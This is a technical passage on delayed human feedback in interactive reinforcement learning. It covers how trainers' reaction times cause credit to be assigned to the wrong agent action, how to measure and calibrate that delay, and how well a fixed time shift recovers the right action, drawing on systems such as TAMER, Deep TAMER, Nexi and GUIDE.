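# Delayed human feedback and assigning credit to the right agent action

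## Why late feedback is hard to attribute

In interactive shaping, a person (the trainer) trains a robot or a game-playing program (the agent) by watching it act and signaling approval or disapproval. A signal can be a button press, a spoken "good" or "bad", or anything else that software can turn into a number. It always comes late because the trainer needs time to see what happened, judge it and respond. The agent keeps acting in the meantime, so the learning software has to work out which action each signal was about.

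Suppose a robot should turn right to face an object, but it starts turning left at time zero and corrects itself one second later. The trainer notices the mistake at 0.5 seconds and takes another 0.7 seconds to press the "bad" button. By then, at 1.2 seconds, the robot is already turning right. The simplest rule, timestamp matching, assigns each signal to the action running when the signal arrives, so it penalizes the correction instead of the mistake. With no other feedback, the robot now rates turning right below turning left in similar situations.

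*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, describes how Knox taught a wheeled robot named Nexi using a handheld remote with one button for +1 and one for −1. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. After each change of action, it took a moment to start moving visibly, so the trainer saw the action begin later than the robot's log recorded, and some feedback went to the wrong action. The team made turns last 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds, long enough for a trainer to see an action and respond to it. The robot's lag is in addition to feedback delay, which is the time between the trainer seeing the judged event and the software recording the signal.

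Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical scores for what it does. In this field, a *state* is the description of the situation that the agent acts on. For Nexi, the state was the distance and angle to an object that the trainer moved around. A *time step* is the interval during which the agent is in one state and carries out one chosen *action*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Many shaping systems also learn a *feedback model*, which predicts what feedback the trainer would give to an action in a state, and then pick the action with the highest predicted feedback.

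### What the learner records and what it lacks

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, write the problem down compactly. The agent's experience is a series of records

$$x_i = (s_i, a_i, t^s_i, t^e_i),$$

each holding a state, an action, and the times at which that time step started and ended. The trainer's signals form a separate series

$$y_j = (h_j, t^f_j),$$

each holding a value and an arrival time. In the example above the learner has $x_1$ = (facing left of the object, turn left, 0.0, 1.0), $x_2$ = (further left, turn right, 1.0, 2.0) and $y_1$ = (−1, 1.2).

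Nothing links the series of feedback signals to the series of state-action records. Let $z_j$ be the number of the record that signal $j$ was about, its target action. If the learner had $z_j$, it could use ordinary supervised learning to adjust the feedback model until the prediction for $(s_{z_j}, a_{z_j})$ was close to $h_j$. But the learner has only the signal's arrival time, without the delay it would need to find the target.

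Feedback signals also don't match actions one to one. Most actions may get no signal. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that the software agent Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions in the text-based chat world LambdaMOO over five months in 2000 and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. Missing feedback is also hard to interpret. Some of Cobot's users stopped responding because they were satisfied, while other trainers may have looked away. A trainer may also press a button several times to make one judgment stronger, or press it once to judge several actions.

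For simplicity, much of the work on this problem assumes that each feedback signal is aimed at exactly one state and action. Knox and Stone (2009) make this assumption in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They concede that it will sometimes be wrong, but expect the errors to do little harm because their method spreads credit over recent steps.

Feedback may even be about an action the agent has not yet taken. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a dog staring at a cupcake, whose owner shouts "No!" at what the dog is about to do. It also cites an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in a virtual kitchen, where 15 of 18 trainers rewarded the agent for objects in front of it that it had not yet touched. A learner that searches only its record of past actions will credit such feedback to the wrong action.

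### Reaction time, distant consequences and judgments on a whole stretch

"Delayed feedback" can mean quite different things, and a method that deals with one of them may do nothing for the others.

Reaction time is the most obvious cause of delay. The trainer has one event in mind but needs time to judge it and press the button, usually a fraction of a second and sometimes a few seconds.

Reinforcement learning has an older problem that goes by the name of *credit assignment*, and it concerns consequences. The usual example is checkers with a reward of zero until the game ends. The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of future rewards

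$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. To do that it must learn which of its moves brought about the win. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and define it as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a limited amount of experience. The checkers reward isn't late in the way a button press is. It arrives the instant the game is won; it is the cause that lies far back. And the question is about cause and effect, whereas with a trainer's signal the question is what a person meant. A trainer can object to a move that did no harm at all.

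Trainers also judge whole stretches of behavior. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, gave their trainer a separate button for these judgments. The ordinary +1 and −1 buttons affected recent actions, while a +4 button reached much further back. The trainer used it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to reward the whole sequence of turning to face a cylinder, driving up to it and stopping. Measuring the trainer's reaction time exactly would not help much here, because it would show when the trainer made the judgment but not where the stretch began.

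*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies people who supervise an agent and take over the controls when it goes wrong. Some takeovers came late because the supervisor failed to react in time, and others because the supervisor watched a small error grow and waited to see whether the agent would recover. If a robot veers off its path and the supervisor grabs the controls just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees and may never learn not to veer. Zhu and colleagues model a takeover as the point at which the total error over a window of past steps crosses the supervisor's threshold, so the cause is often a run of small errors rather than a single mistake. They found that the agent learned less from late takeovers than from prompt ones, and they describe the problem as common and largely unaddressed.

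### What an attentive trainer takes off the learner's hands

Knox and Stone argue that the checkers problem mostly goes away when a person is watching. A trainer who understands the task can see that a move will lead to trouble twenty moves later and object to it now. Their feedback already includes this long-range judgment, so the learner only has to work out which action within a short window the trainer meant, rather than trace consequences through the whole history. In TAMER, their training framework, the agent therefore picks whatever action it expects the trainer to like best right now, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to zero.

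The position paper with Fasel from the same year is more cautious. It conjectures that modeling the trainer "largely removes" credit assignment, and it describes its conjectures as experimentally untested. Its supporting example is Tetris, where a badly placed piece can spoil the board for a long time, yet agents that learned only from trainers' immediate judgments played decently within a few games. This is fair evidence that trainers can account for a move's long-term effects in Tetris, but hardly evidence about the short window, because Tetris moves slowly enough that the window barely matters.

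The argument also assumes that the trainer can foresee the results of an action. A trainer who plays checkers badly will object when a piece is lost rather than when the agent makes the losing move, so the agent must again work out which earlier move caused the loss. Knox and Stone leave open what to do when the trainer cannot judge behavior promptly, for instance because part of it is out of sight or its results take time to appear.

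Another difficulty is that trainers seem to grade improvement as well as quality, so even correctly attributed feedback isn't quite a fixed rating of the action. MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog whose moves were scripted in advance, rating its behavior on a scale from −50 to 50. Trainers who had previously seen the dog behave badly gave a middling step an average rating of +9.8, while those who had seen it behave well gave the same step −10.8.

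### When the delay matters

Whether the short window causes trouble depends on how long the delay is relative to a time step. Knox and Stone chose two tasks with very different time steps. In Tetris, they counted the final placement of a piece as one action, and the agent made fewer than one placement per second, so trainers could easily respond to each. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb out, and the agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a trainer responds half a second after an event, the agent has made three or four more decisions, so matching feedback to actions by timestamp will almost never find the right one.

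Suppose each time step lasts $L$ seconds and feedback arrives after a constant delay $d$. If the trainer always reacts to the very start of an action, timestamp matching works whenever $d$ is less than $L$. If the trainer instead reacts to an event that is equally likely to occur at any point in the step, the signal arrives during the right step with probability $1 - d/L$, or never if $d$ exceeds $L$. With a half-second delay and two-second steps, that probability is 75 percent. So even a slow task can produce a fair number of misplaced signals, depending on what in the action the trainer responds to.

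Variation in the delay matters as well as its size. If every signal came exactly three seconds late, the learner could subtract three seconds and recover the target perfectly, even at 150 milliseconds a step. But when delays range from $d_{\min}$ to $d_{\max}$, the judged event could lie anywhere in an interval of length $d_{\max} - d_{\min}$, and every time step that overlaps this interval is a candidate. The table shows the number of candidates at several speeds for delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, a rough range that MacGlashan and colleagues give for human reaction to an agent's behavior. The fastest entry is a prosthesis controller with 5-millisecond steps, which Knox and Stone (2014) mention in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

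| Task | Length of a time step | Steps that could be the target |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | about 2 s | 1 or 2 |
| Nexi, moving forward or staying | 1.5 s | 1 or 2 |
| Mountain Car | 0.15 s | about 5 |
| TurtleBot | 0.033 s | 19 or 20 |
| Prosthesis controller | 0.005 s | about 120 |

No one has established how fast an agent must act before trainers can no longer label single actions. Knox and Stone believed, from experience and from studies of response times, that several seconds per step is slow enough and several steps per second is too fast. They had not studied the range between. There is also no agreement on how far back a learner should look for the action that prompted the feedback. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) compares windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds on one task and reports average success rates of 69, 71 and 76 percent. With standard deviations above 40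 points and five training runs per setting, the results are far too noisy to rank the three windows.

Having many candidate actions does little harm when the candidates are nearly identical. The TurtleBot may choose "forward" thirty times in a row from similar camera images, and crediting feedback to a step ten away from the right one within that run does almost no harm. The serious errors happen around a change of action, as in the opening example. Nexi's designers limited these errors early in training by having the robot repeat its previous action when several actions had the same predicted feedback, which kept changes of action to a minimum.

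### Earlier systems that treated signals as ordinary reward

Before TAMER, systems that learned from people generally used human feedback in standard reinforcement learning as though the environment had produced it. Cobot credited any reward or punishment to its most recent self-initiated action, and the algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. Since Cobot acted only every few minutes, a second or two of delay made little difference. Its attribution errors arose instead because it also replied to users who addressed it. Isbell and colleagues note that some people rewarded or punished those replies, and the learning algorithm attributed that feedback to an unrelated action.

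Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen agent added the trainer's signal to the environment's reward and learned from the sum. Neither system modeled the delay. For a faster agent this conflicts with an assumption of standard reinforcement learning, that reward depends only on the current state and action. A late signal depends on earlier ones too:

$$P(h \mid s_t, a_t) \neq P(h \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots).$$

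Standard methods pass part of a reward back to earlier actions, so the action the trainer meant gets some credit, but discounting reduces it. The kitchen agent used a discount factor of 0.75. A signal that arrives three steps late therefore counts in full toward the return of the action running at the time, but only at $0.75^3$, or 42 percent, toward the return of the action the trainer meant.

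## Measuring how late people respond

To credit the right action more often, a learner needs an estimate of how late the trainer's signals arrive. Designers have mostly assumed a figure for this delay. Measuring it takes little equipment but requires recording the right times.

### Which times to record

The clock should start when an action becomes visible to the trainer, which can be well after the software commanded it. The whole interval from command to recorded signal breaks down as

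$$t_{\text{recorded}} - t_{\text{commanded}} = \ell_{\text{display}} + \underbrace{p + j + m + \ell_{\text{device}}}_{\text{feedback delay}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{display}}$ is the time before the action shows on the screen or in the robot's movement. The trainer then takes $p$ to perceive it, $j$ to judge it and $m$ to move a finger, and the button press takes $\ell_{\text{device}}$ to reach the log.

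On the robot Nexi, the display lag occurred only after a change of action, so a designer could not correct for it by adding a constant to the feedback delay. Suppose the software switches a robot from a left turn to a right turn at 10.0 seconds, but the robot keeps visibly turning left until 10.3. At 10.2 the trainer sees the left turn, dislikes it, and presses "bad", which the log records at 10.9. Subtracting the correct feedback delay of 0.7 seconds gives 10.2, but the command log shows a right turn at that time, so the right turn gets the blame. A log of visible movement would have correctly matched the feedback to the left turn.

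Button presses need their own timestamps too. In the basic version of TAMER, Knox and Stone have the agent collect, at each time step, all the feedback given since the previous one. This is good enough for learning Tetris, but logging presses this way rounds each one to the end of a step, and with two-second steps the rounding error can be larger than the delay itself. Recording both times on the trainer's own computer is easiest because it avoids having to synchronize two clocks. To find the machine's share of the delay, a designer can make a key press change the screen and film both with a high-speed camera. The time between the press and the change is the device lag plus the display lag.

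The rest of the delay comes from the trainer. Noticing an error can be very quick. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), Poole and Lee put the peaks of the brain's electrical response to an error at roughly 0.08 to 0.5 seconds after the event. Deciding what to do about the error and pressing a button take longer, and how much longer depends on the judgment.

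### What response-time experiments support

Knox and Stone drew on a 1984 study in which William Hockley timed people as they searched for a target either in a display or in a set of items they had memorized. Having more items to search slowed people down in both tasks. In the visual search, the whole distribution of response times moved later, including the fastest responses. In the memory search, the fastest responses stayed about the same but the slow ones became slower, giving the distribution a longer right tail.

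If a harder judgment delays every response, the learner should skip more of the recent past before it starts assigning credit. The learner should start in the same place but look further back if the harder judgment delays only some responses.

Knox and Stone cite Hockley for a narrower claim, that trainers cannot respond in less than 0.2 seconds. The plot they reprint shows only one participant's "no" answers, which is weak evidence. *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?* (Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2011) provides better support. Its 28 participants each completed about 4,000 trials of one of three searches. The easiest was for a red vertical bar among green ones. In the next, the other bars were green vertical or red horizontal, so color alone didn't identify the target. The hardest was for a digital 2 among digital 5s. Out of nearly 112,000 responses,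 the team discarded 80 for being faster than 0.2 seconds or slower than an upper limit of 4 or 8 seconds. So fewer than one response in a thousand took less than 0.2 seconds.

The upper end is much less settled. Palmer and colleagues note that each additional item typically adds almost no time to the easiest search, about 10 milliseconds to the middle one, and 30 to 60 milliseconds to the hardest. Going from their smallest display (3 items) to their largest (18) would therefore add 0.45 to 0.9 seconds to the average response in the hardest search. Their plots of individual response times run to 1 second for the easiest search and 6 seconds for the hardest. All three searches were yes-or-no questions about a still picture.

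Response times are also lopsided, with a steep rise and a long tail of slow responses. Palmer and colleagues tried several curves with this shape, and all of them fit far better than the symmetrical bell curve. One was the gamma distribution with an adjustable starting time:

$$f(x) = \frac{(x-x_0)^{k-1}\, e^{-(x-x_0)/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}} \quad \text{for } x > x_0.$$

No response comes before $x_0$, the shape $k$ controls how lopsided the curve is, and the scale $\theta$ stretches it. The fitted $k$ stayed between about 2 and 3 in nearly every condition. Harder searches had a larger scale and a later starting time.

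Knox and Stone illustrate their method with a gamma distribution of shape 2.0 and scale 0.28, which has a mean of 0.56 seconds. The shape agrees well with the later experiments, but the curve starts at zero. The share of it that falls below 0.2 seconds is

$$1 - e^{-0.2/0.28}\left(1 + \frac{0.2}{0.28}\right) \approx 0.16.$$

So the example curve has 16 percent of its probability in a range where, according to the same paper, their densities are always zero. Two obvious repairs give different mean delays. Cutting off everything below 0.2 seconds and rescaling the rest gives a mean of 0.64 seconds, while sliding the whole curve to the right by 0.2 seconds gives 0.76. Knox and Stone don't say which they intended. Sliding is closer to what Palmer and colleagues fitted, though their results also suggest that the starting time should be later for harder judgments.

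These figures probably understate how long trainers take. Participants in a search experiment know when each trial begins and have to answer every time, while a trainer watches continuous behavior and has to decide whether anything in it deserves a response. The exception is a trainer who sees a mistake coming and presses early, in which case the delay is shorter than even the 0.2-second minimum.

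### The lag of people who rate continuously

Researchers who study emotion have a similar timing problem. They ask people to watch a recording and move a cursor up or down as the speaker's emotion changes, then train software on the resulting trace. If the trace lags behind the recording, the software is trained to match each rating to the wrong moment.

In *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, Mariooryad and Busso (2013) measured how late raters reacted to recordings of people talking to an operator who played emotional characters. They chose five moments with a clear change of expression and found by eye when each of six raters reacted. The average lag was 3.18 seconds on a scale from calm to active and 3.45 seconds on a scale from negative to positive. Most reactions came 1 to 6 seconds late, and in 5 of the 60 cases the rater didn't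 react at all.

Reaction times varied between raters and also from event to event for the same rater. On the calm-to-active scale, the standard deviation among raters reacting to the same event averaged 1.30 seconds, while the standard deviation among events for the same rater was 1.73 seconds. On the other scale, one rater took 2.72 seconds to react to one event and 9.92 seconds to react to another. These figures come from only five events, but they suggest that much of the uncertainty about reaction time remains even when the rater is known.

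The same researchers also estimated the lag automatically, using 44 sessions. Software measured the speaker's facial movements $F$ in every frame. They then shifted the ratings $A$ by every delay $\tau$ from 0 to 15 seconds in steps of 40 milliseconds and looked for the shift at which the two were most closely related:

$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau} I(F; A^{\tau}), \qquad I(F;A^\tau) = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det\Sigma_{F}\,\det\Sigma_{A}}{\det\Sigma}.$$

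Here $A^\tau$ is the shifted ratings and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The second formula assumes that both follow normal distributions, so $I$ depends only on their covariance matrices $\Sigma_F$ and $\Sigma_A$ and the joint matrix $\Sigma$. When the curve had several peaks, Mariooryad and Busso chose the earliest.

With all raters combined, this method gave a lag of 5.44 seconds for the calm-to-active scale and 4.08 seconds for the negative-to-positive scale. These are longer than the lags found by eye, probably in part because the method finds where the whole trace fits best, and a cursor needs time to travel after it starts to move. Individual raters' estimated lags, averaged over the scales, ranged from 2.3 to 9.8 seconds. The rater with the longest estimated lag also had the longest average lag by eye.

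Correcting for the lag helped, but more detailed corrections weren't reliably better. In one test, a classifier sorted segments of speech into two emotional classes from facial features. Its accuracy was 55.8 percent with unshifted ratings and 63.1 percent when the researchers moved every rating back by 3 seconds. Using the estimated lag common to all raters gave 63.0 percent, and using a separate lag for each rater gave 61.0 percent. In a four-class test on the calm-to-active scale, accuracy was 34.1 percent with the 3-second shift, 39.5 percent with the common lag, and 38.3 percent with separate lags. The comparison is imperfect because shifting the ratings also changes the labels that the classifier has to predict.

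These numbers don't apply directly to trainers who press a button, because emotion raters judge something subtle that builds up gradually, and they report it by steering a cursor. But some systems do collect feedback by cursor, and for those a lag of several seconds is a serious possibility.

### The delays that learning systems have assumed

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had trainers rate an agent continuously by hovering a mouse over a scale while the agent played simple video games. The table compares the delays assumed in *GUIDE* and in earlier systems.

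| Source | Assumed delay | Task and time step | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone | gamma(2.0, 0.28), mean 0.56 s | None, illustration only | Chosen as an example |
| Knox and Stone | Uniform, 0.2 to 0.6 s | Mountain Car, 0.15 s | Lower limit from response-time research, no reason given for the upper |
| Knox and colleagues | Uniform, 0.2 to 0.8 s | Nexi, 1.5 or 2.5 s | Inherited from earlier work |
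| MacGlashan and colleagues | Fixed, 0.198 s | TurtleBot, 0.033 s | Six steps, matching the low end of an inherited range |
| Warnell and colleagues | Uniform, 0.2 to 4 s | Atari Bowling, about 0.05 s | No reason given |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed, 2 s | Modified Atari Bowling, one roll per action | Preliminary trials by the authors |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed, 1 s | Treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, moves toward chosen points | Preliminary trials by the authors |

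The fixed delays differ by a factor of ten. Some of this variation is reasonable, because the tasks and interfaces differ, and MacGlashan and colleagues also used a method that spreads feedback to actions further back than their 0.198 seconds. But the differences don't come from measuring the trainers. Numbers can become standard through reuse. MacGlashan and colleagues took the range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds from Knox's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward*, and so did the Nexi team, which included Knox. Neither group reports checking the range against its own trainer, who in both cases was one of the authors.

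Warnell and colleagues chose a far wider window for Bowling. At 20 steps a second, it covers 76 time steps, compared with 12 for a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Its midpoint is 2.1 seconds, close to the 2 seconds that Zhang and colleagues later chose for their version of the game. This is only weak evidence that people take about two seconds to judge a bowling move, because the later team worked from the earlier system and used the same window in their comparison with it.

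Zhang and colleagues at least fitted their delay values to each game. They tried different shifts on themselves and kept the ones that best lined up the feedback with the actions they had meant. They don't report how far the delays varied around those values. They acknowledge that delay varies between tasks and people, yet used the same shift for all 50 participants in a given game.

Their results hint that this had a drawback. Before training, each participant took a reflex test with six trials, clicking as fast as possible when the screen turned from yellow to green. In hide-and-seek, the fastest of the games, people with quicker reflexes trained better agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quicker responses matched better with the right actions. That would make sense if 1 second suited quick people and was too short for slower ones. But quick people may also follow a fast game better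 and so give more accurate ratings, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. The statistics also call for some caution, because the paper prints the overall correlation between test ranking and training results as 7.522, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

A poor choice of delay can also distort a comparison between systems. In the two navigation games, Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with a modified Deep TAMER whose credit window ran from 0.2 to 1 second. Their trials had put the best shift at 1 second, the upper end of that window. If trainers' delays varied evenly around 1 second in both systems, about half of the signals to Deep TAMER would have been about actions it could not credit. But the Deep TAMER trainers used a different interface, with separate feedback buttons, and may have responded faster. Without measured delays, we can't tell how much of GUIDE's advantage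 came from Deep TAMER's window.

### Calibrating for a trainer and a task

A designer can measure the delay directly by showing the trainer behavior whose quality and timing are known. Researchers who study continuous rating use similar tests. *A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-Time Annotations* tests its method by comparing corrected ratings with the known true values in an experiment. In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues propose short tests of how reliably a person rates audiovisual material in real time.

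To measure how late people respond to an agent, the designer can use a recording or a scripted run of the actual task. The agent behaves normally, then does something clearly good or bad at a moment the designer has marked. The trainer watches the same screen and uses the same buttons as in training. Events should be further apart than the longest plausible delay, say eight seconds for a button, so that each response can belong to only one event. The gaps should also vary, or the trainer will learn the rhythm and start pressing early.

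The script needs to include both good and bad events, because people may take different amounts of time to judge them. In Palmer and colleagues' harder searches, people took longer to decide that a target was absent than to report finding one. By analogy, a trainer may be slower to conclude that nothing is wrong than to spot a mistake.

The delay for each event is the time from when the event becomes visible to the first response. Later presses are ignored because they may only add emphasis. The designer should also leave missed events and responses with the wrong sign out of the delay distribution, but count them separately to measure how often feedback is missing or mistaken even under easy conditions.

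The next job is to fit a curve. Maximum likelihood is the usual method and can fit the starting time, shape and scale of the gamma distribution together. If the designer fixes the starting time $x_0$ just below the fastest genuine response, the mean $\bar{d}$ and standard deviation $s$ of the delays give a quick estimate of the other two:

$$k = \frac{(\bar{d}-x_0)^2}{s^2}, \qquad \theta = \frac{s^2}{\bar{d}-x_0}.$$

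A mean of 0.90 seconds, a standard deviation of 0.35 seconds and a starting time of 0.30 seconds give a shape of about 2.9 and a scale of about 0.20 seconds.

How many events this takes depends on what the learner needs. With that standard deviation, the mean delay from 40 events would have a standard error of about 0.055 seconds. That is precise enough for Nexi, and it is less than two time steps for the TurtleBot. The slow tail is much harder to estimate, because the slowest 5 percent of 40 responses is only two responses. Palmer and colleagues collected about 500 trials per person in each condition to estimate the shape of the distribution reliably, and few trainers would complete that many. With a few dozen events, it is more sensible to use a simple range that covers nearly all the observed delays, or to pool data from several trainers to estimate the shape and estimate only the average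 delay for each person.

Calibration will tend to underestimate how long people take to respond in training. During calibration they know an event is coming, and the events are clear by design, whereas much of what an agent does in training is borderline. Including some ambiguous behavior in the calibration helps, but makes it less certain which moment the trainer reacted to.

A designer can also estimate the delay from ordinary training sessions by shifting the feedback in time until it best matches a measurement of the agent's behavior, as Mariooryad and Busso did with facial movements. For a robot that should follow a path, the measurement could be its distance from the path. This needs no special session, and the designer can repeat it as the trainer gets tired or more practiced. It works only if the measurement closely tracks what the trainer is judging. When Mariooryad and Busso used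 features of the speaker's voice instead of facial movements, the relationship was too weak and noisy to give consistent delays. The method also gives a single best shift rather than a distribution, so it cannot replace the scripted events when a learner depends on how much the delay varies.

With any of these methods, the result applies only to one trainer, one task and one interface. The designer needs to recalibrate for each new trainer, and also when the same trainer switches from buttons to a cursor, or from a game with obvious mistakes to one where good and bad moves look alike.

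## Moving feedback back by a fixed delay

The simplest use for a delay estimate is to subtract it. If a signal arrives at 14.3 seconds and the trainer usually takes 0.8 seconds, the learner looks up the action that was running at 13.5 and gives it all the credit. In the notation for records and signals, the target is the record $i$ with

$$t^s_i \le t^f_j - d < t^e_i,$$

where $d$ is the fixed shift. Setting $d$ to zero gives timestamp matching, so the same calculation shows how well both rules work.

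### How often the signal hits the right step

Let $T$ be the length of a time step and $D$ the feedback delay, which varies from signal to signal. Suppose the trainer judges something that happens $u$ seconds into the target step, and that $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $T$. The signal arrives $u + D$ seconds after the step began, and the shift moves it to $u + D - d$. It hits the right step if

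$$0 \le u + (D - d) < T.$$

When the delay is longer than the shift, the signal ends up $D - d$ too late. It stays inside the step only if the judged moment came at least that long before the step's end, which has probability $1 - (D-d)/T$. When the delay is shorter than the shift, the signal ends up too early, and the same reasoning gives $1 - (d-D)/T$. An error of $T$ or more always misses. Averaging over the possible delays gives

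$$P(\text{hit}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|D-d|}{T}\right)\right].$$

Suppose an agent takes one-second steps and feedback delays are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, the range Knox and Stone assumed for Mountain Car. Without a shift, the average error is the average delay, 0.4 seconds, so 60 percent of signals are credited to the right action. Moving feedback back by 0.4 seconds reduces the average error to 0.1 seconds and raises that share to 90 percent.

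Mountain Car's steps last 0.15 seconds. Every delay in the range is longer than that, so timestamp matching never credits the right action. Constant shifts of 0.35 to 0.45 seconds do best, crediting the right action 37.5 percent of the time. For the TurtleBot, with steps of 33 milliseconds and delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, the best constant shift is right about 5.5 percent of the time.

| Step length | Range of delays | Hits with no shift | Hits with the best shift |
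|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s (Nexi, turning) | 0.2 to 0.8 s | 80% | 94% |
| 1.5 s (Nexi, other actions) | 0.2 to 0.8 s | 67% | 90% |
| 1 s | 0.2 to 0.6 s | 60% | 90% |
| 0.15 s (Mountain Car) | 0.2 to 0.6 s | 0% | 37.5% |
| 0.033 s (TurtleBot) | 0.2 to 0.8 s | 0% | 5.5% |

Subtracting a constant removes the average delay and leaves the spread as wide as before. If the delays are spread evenly over a range of width $R$, the best possible hit rate is

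$$1 - \frac{R}{4T} \;\text{ when } R \le 2T, \qquad \frac{T}{R} \;\text{ when } R \ge 2T.$$

The average delay doesn't appear in either expression.

A shift still helps with a fast agent, because it leaves smaller errors than timestamp matching does. In Mountain Car, timestamp matching puts 73 percent of signals two or three steps late and another 19 percent four steps late. With a 0.4-second shift, 96 percent land on the right step or one next to it.

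Real delays have a long tail of slow responses, so the best constant depends on the length of the steps. When the steps are longer than any likely error, the hit rate depends on the average distance between $D$ and $d$, so the best shift is the median delay, which minimizes that distance. When the steps are very short, the hit rate is roughly $T$ times the probability density at $d$, so the best shift is the most common delay. For a gamma curve with a starting time of 0.30 seconds, a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.35, the median is about 0.83 seconds and the most common delay about 0.70. The mean is slightly too long in both cases.

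The assumption about $u$ matters more. Suppose a trainer reacts to the first instant of each action. With one-second steps and delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, timestamp matching is right every time, but the "best" shift of 0.4 seconds is right only half the time, because it assigns every response faster than 0.4 seconds to the previous action. If the trainer instead waits to see how each action turns out, timestamp matching is always wrong, and only a shift between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds assigns every response correctly. A designer should therefore find out what trainers react to before choosing the shift.

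### Punished recoveries and other misplaced signals

Errors in assigning feedback aren't spread evenly over the agent's actions. When blame is assigned to an action after the mistake, that action is often the one that corrected it, as with the robot that first turned the wrong way.

Suppose the agent makes a mistake on one step and corrects it on the following one. The trainer gives −1 to the mistake and +1 to the correction, and a share $q$ of all signals slips one step late. The average feedback credited to the correction is

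$$(1-q)(+1) + q(-1) = 1 - 2q.$$

With one-second steps and no shift, $q$ is 0.4 and the correction averages only +0.2. Once more than half of the signals slip, the action looks bad. More feedback will not fix this, because the average converges to the wrong value.

The error is worse when trainers object to mistakes but give no feedback on corrections. Every signal assigned to a correction is then a misplaced −1. If the feedback model learns only from steps that received a signal, it will predict −1 for the correction even when only one signal in twenty is assigned to the wrong step.

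Praise has the same problem. In a maze game that ends when the agent finds a treasure, praise for finding it can arrive after the next round has started, and timestamp matching will credit the agent's first move in the new maze. The learner has to keep its log from the previous round and apply the shift across rounds too.

A shift that is too long causes the opposite errors. Blame for a mistake goes to the harmless action before it, and quick praise for a correction goes to the mistake itself. In the example with one-second steps and a 0.4-second shift, 5 percent of signals land too early and 5 percent too late.

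Robots that learn from human takeovers face a similar problem. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms with a reward of +10 for success and a penalty of −1 on the step immediately before a person took control. This is timestamp matching for takeovers. Its advantage is that the person's own correction never receives the penalty. But if the person reacted late, the penalized step may be harmless, or may be the robot's own attempt to recover.

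GAINS tested how consistent the timing was by having two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13 percent differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. A constant shift can't align marks that vary this much when the same person rewatches the same video.

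GAINS leaves the penalty where it is and makes the learner more tolerant of it. It estimates the whole range of possible returns for each action, rather than just the average as an ordinary learner does, then picks actions whose worse outcomes are still acceptable. Its success rate was 22 percent higher than that of RLIF, an earlier method that treats each takeover as a precisely timed sign of failure. The comparison supports the method as a whole, but doesn't show how much of the gain came from coping with late takeovers.

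Penalizing a longer stretch before each takeover is another option, but Zhu and colleagues point out that this would penalize more safe actions. Their method instead learns a cost for each action by comparing whole segments of behavior. A segment that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that did not, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant of errors during the segment with the takeover. An action that also appears in many segments without a takeover can therefore keep a low cost. However, the supervisor has to say afterwards roughly how tolerant they were.

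### When a miss does no harm

When the agent repeats an action, the learner only needs to assign feedback to the right run of steps, so $T$ in the formula becomes the length of the run. Suppose the TurtleBot drives forward for one second, or thirty steps. With delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and a shift of 0.5 seconds, the chance of finding the exact step is still about 5.5 percent, but the chance of finding the right run is 85 percent. The 85 percent is probably too high, because trainers have more reason to respond when the behavior changes, and near a change a small error can put the feedback in the wrong run.

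An error in the shift also matters less when the feedback changes slowly. Suppose a trainer moves a cursor up and down in a sine wave, $f$ cycles per second, and the shift is wrong by $e$ seconds. The correlation between the misplaced wave and the correct one is $\cos(2\pi f e)$. A half-second error therefore gives a correlation of 0.95 if each cycle takes ten seconds, but zero if each cycle takes two.

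Ratings of emotion mostly change slowly. Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, removed all variation faster than 0.5 cycles a second from two sets of ratings, and the filtered ratings agreed almost perfectly with the originals. Feedback on a fast game has to follow faster changes, so the same filtering may lose more information.

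### GUIDE

In GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed shift with 50 trainers who were new to both the tasks and the learning method. Each time the agent made a decision, the software read the trainer's mouse position on the rating scale. It then moved that rating back by a fixed 1 or 2 seconds, depending on the game.

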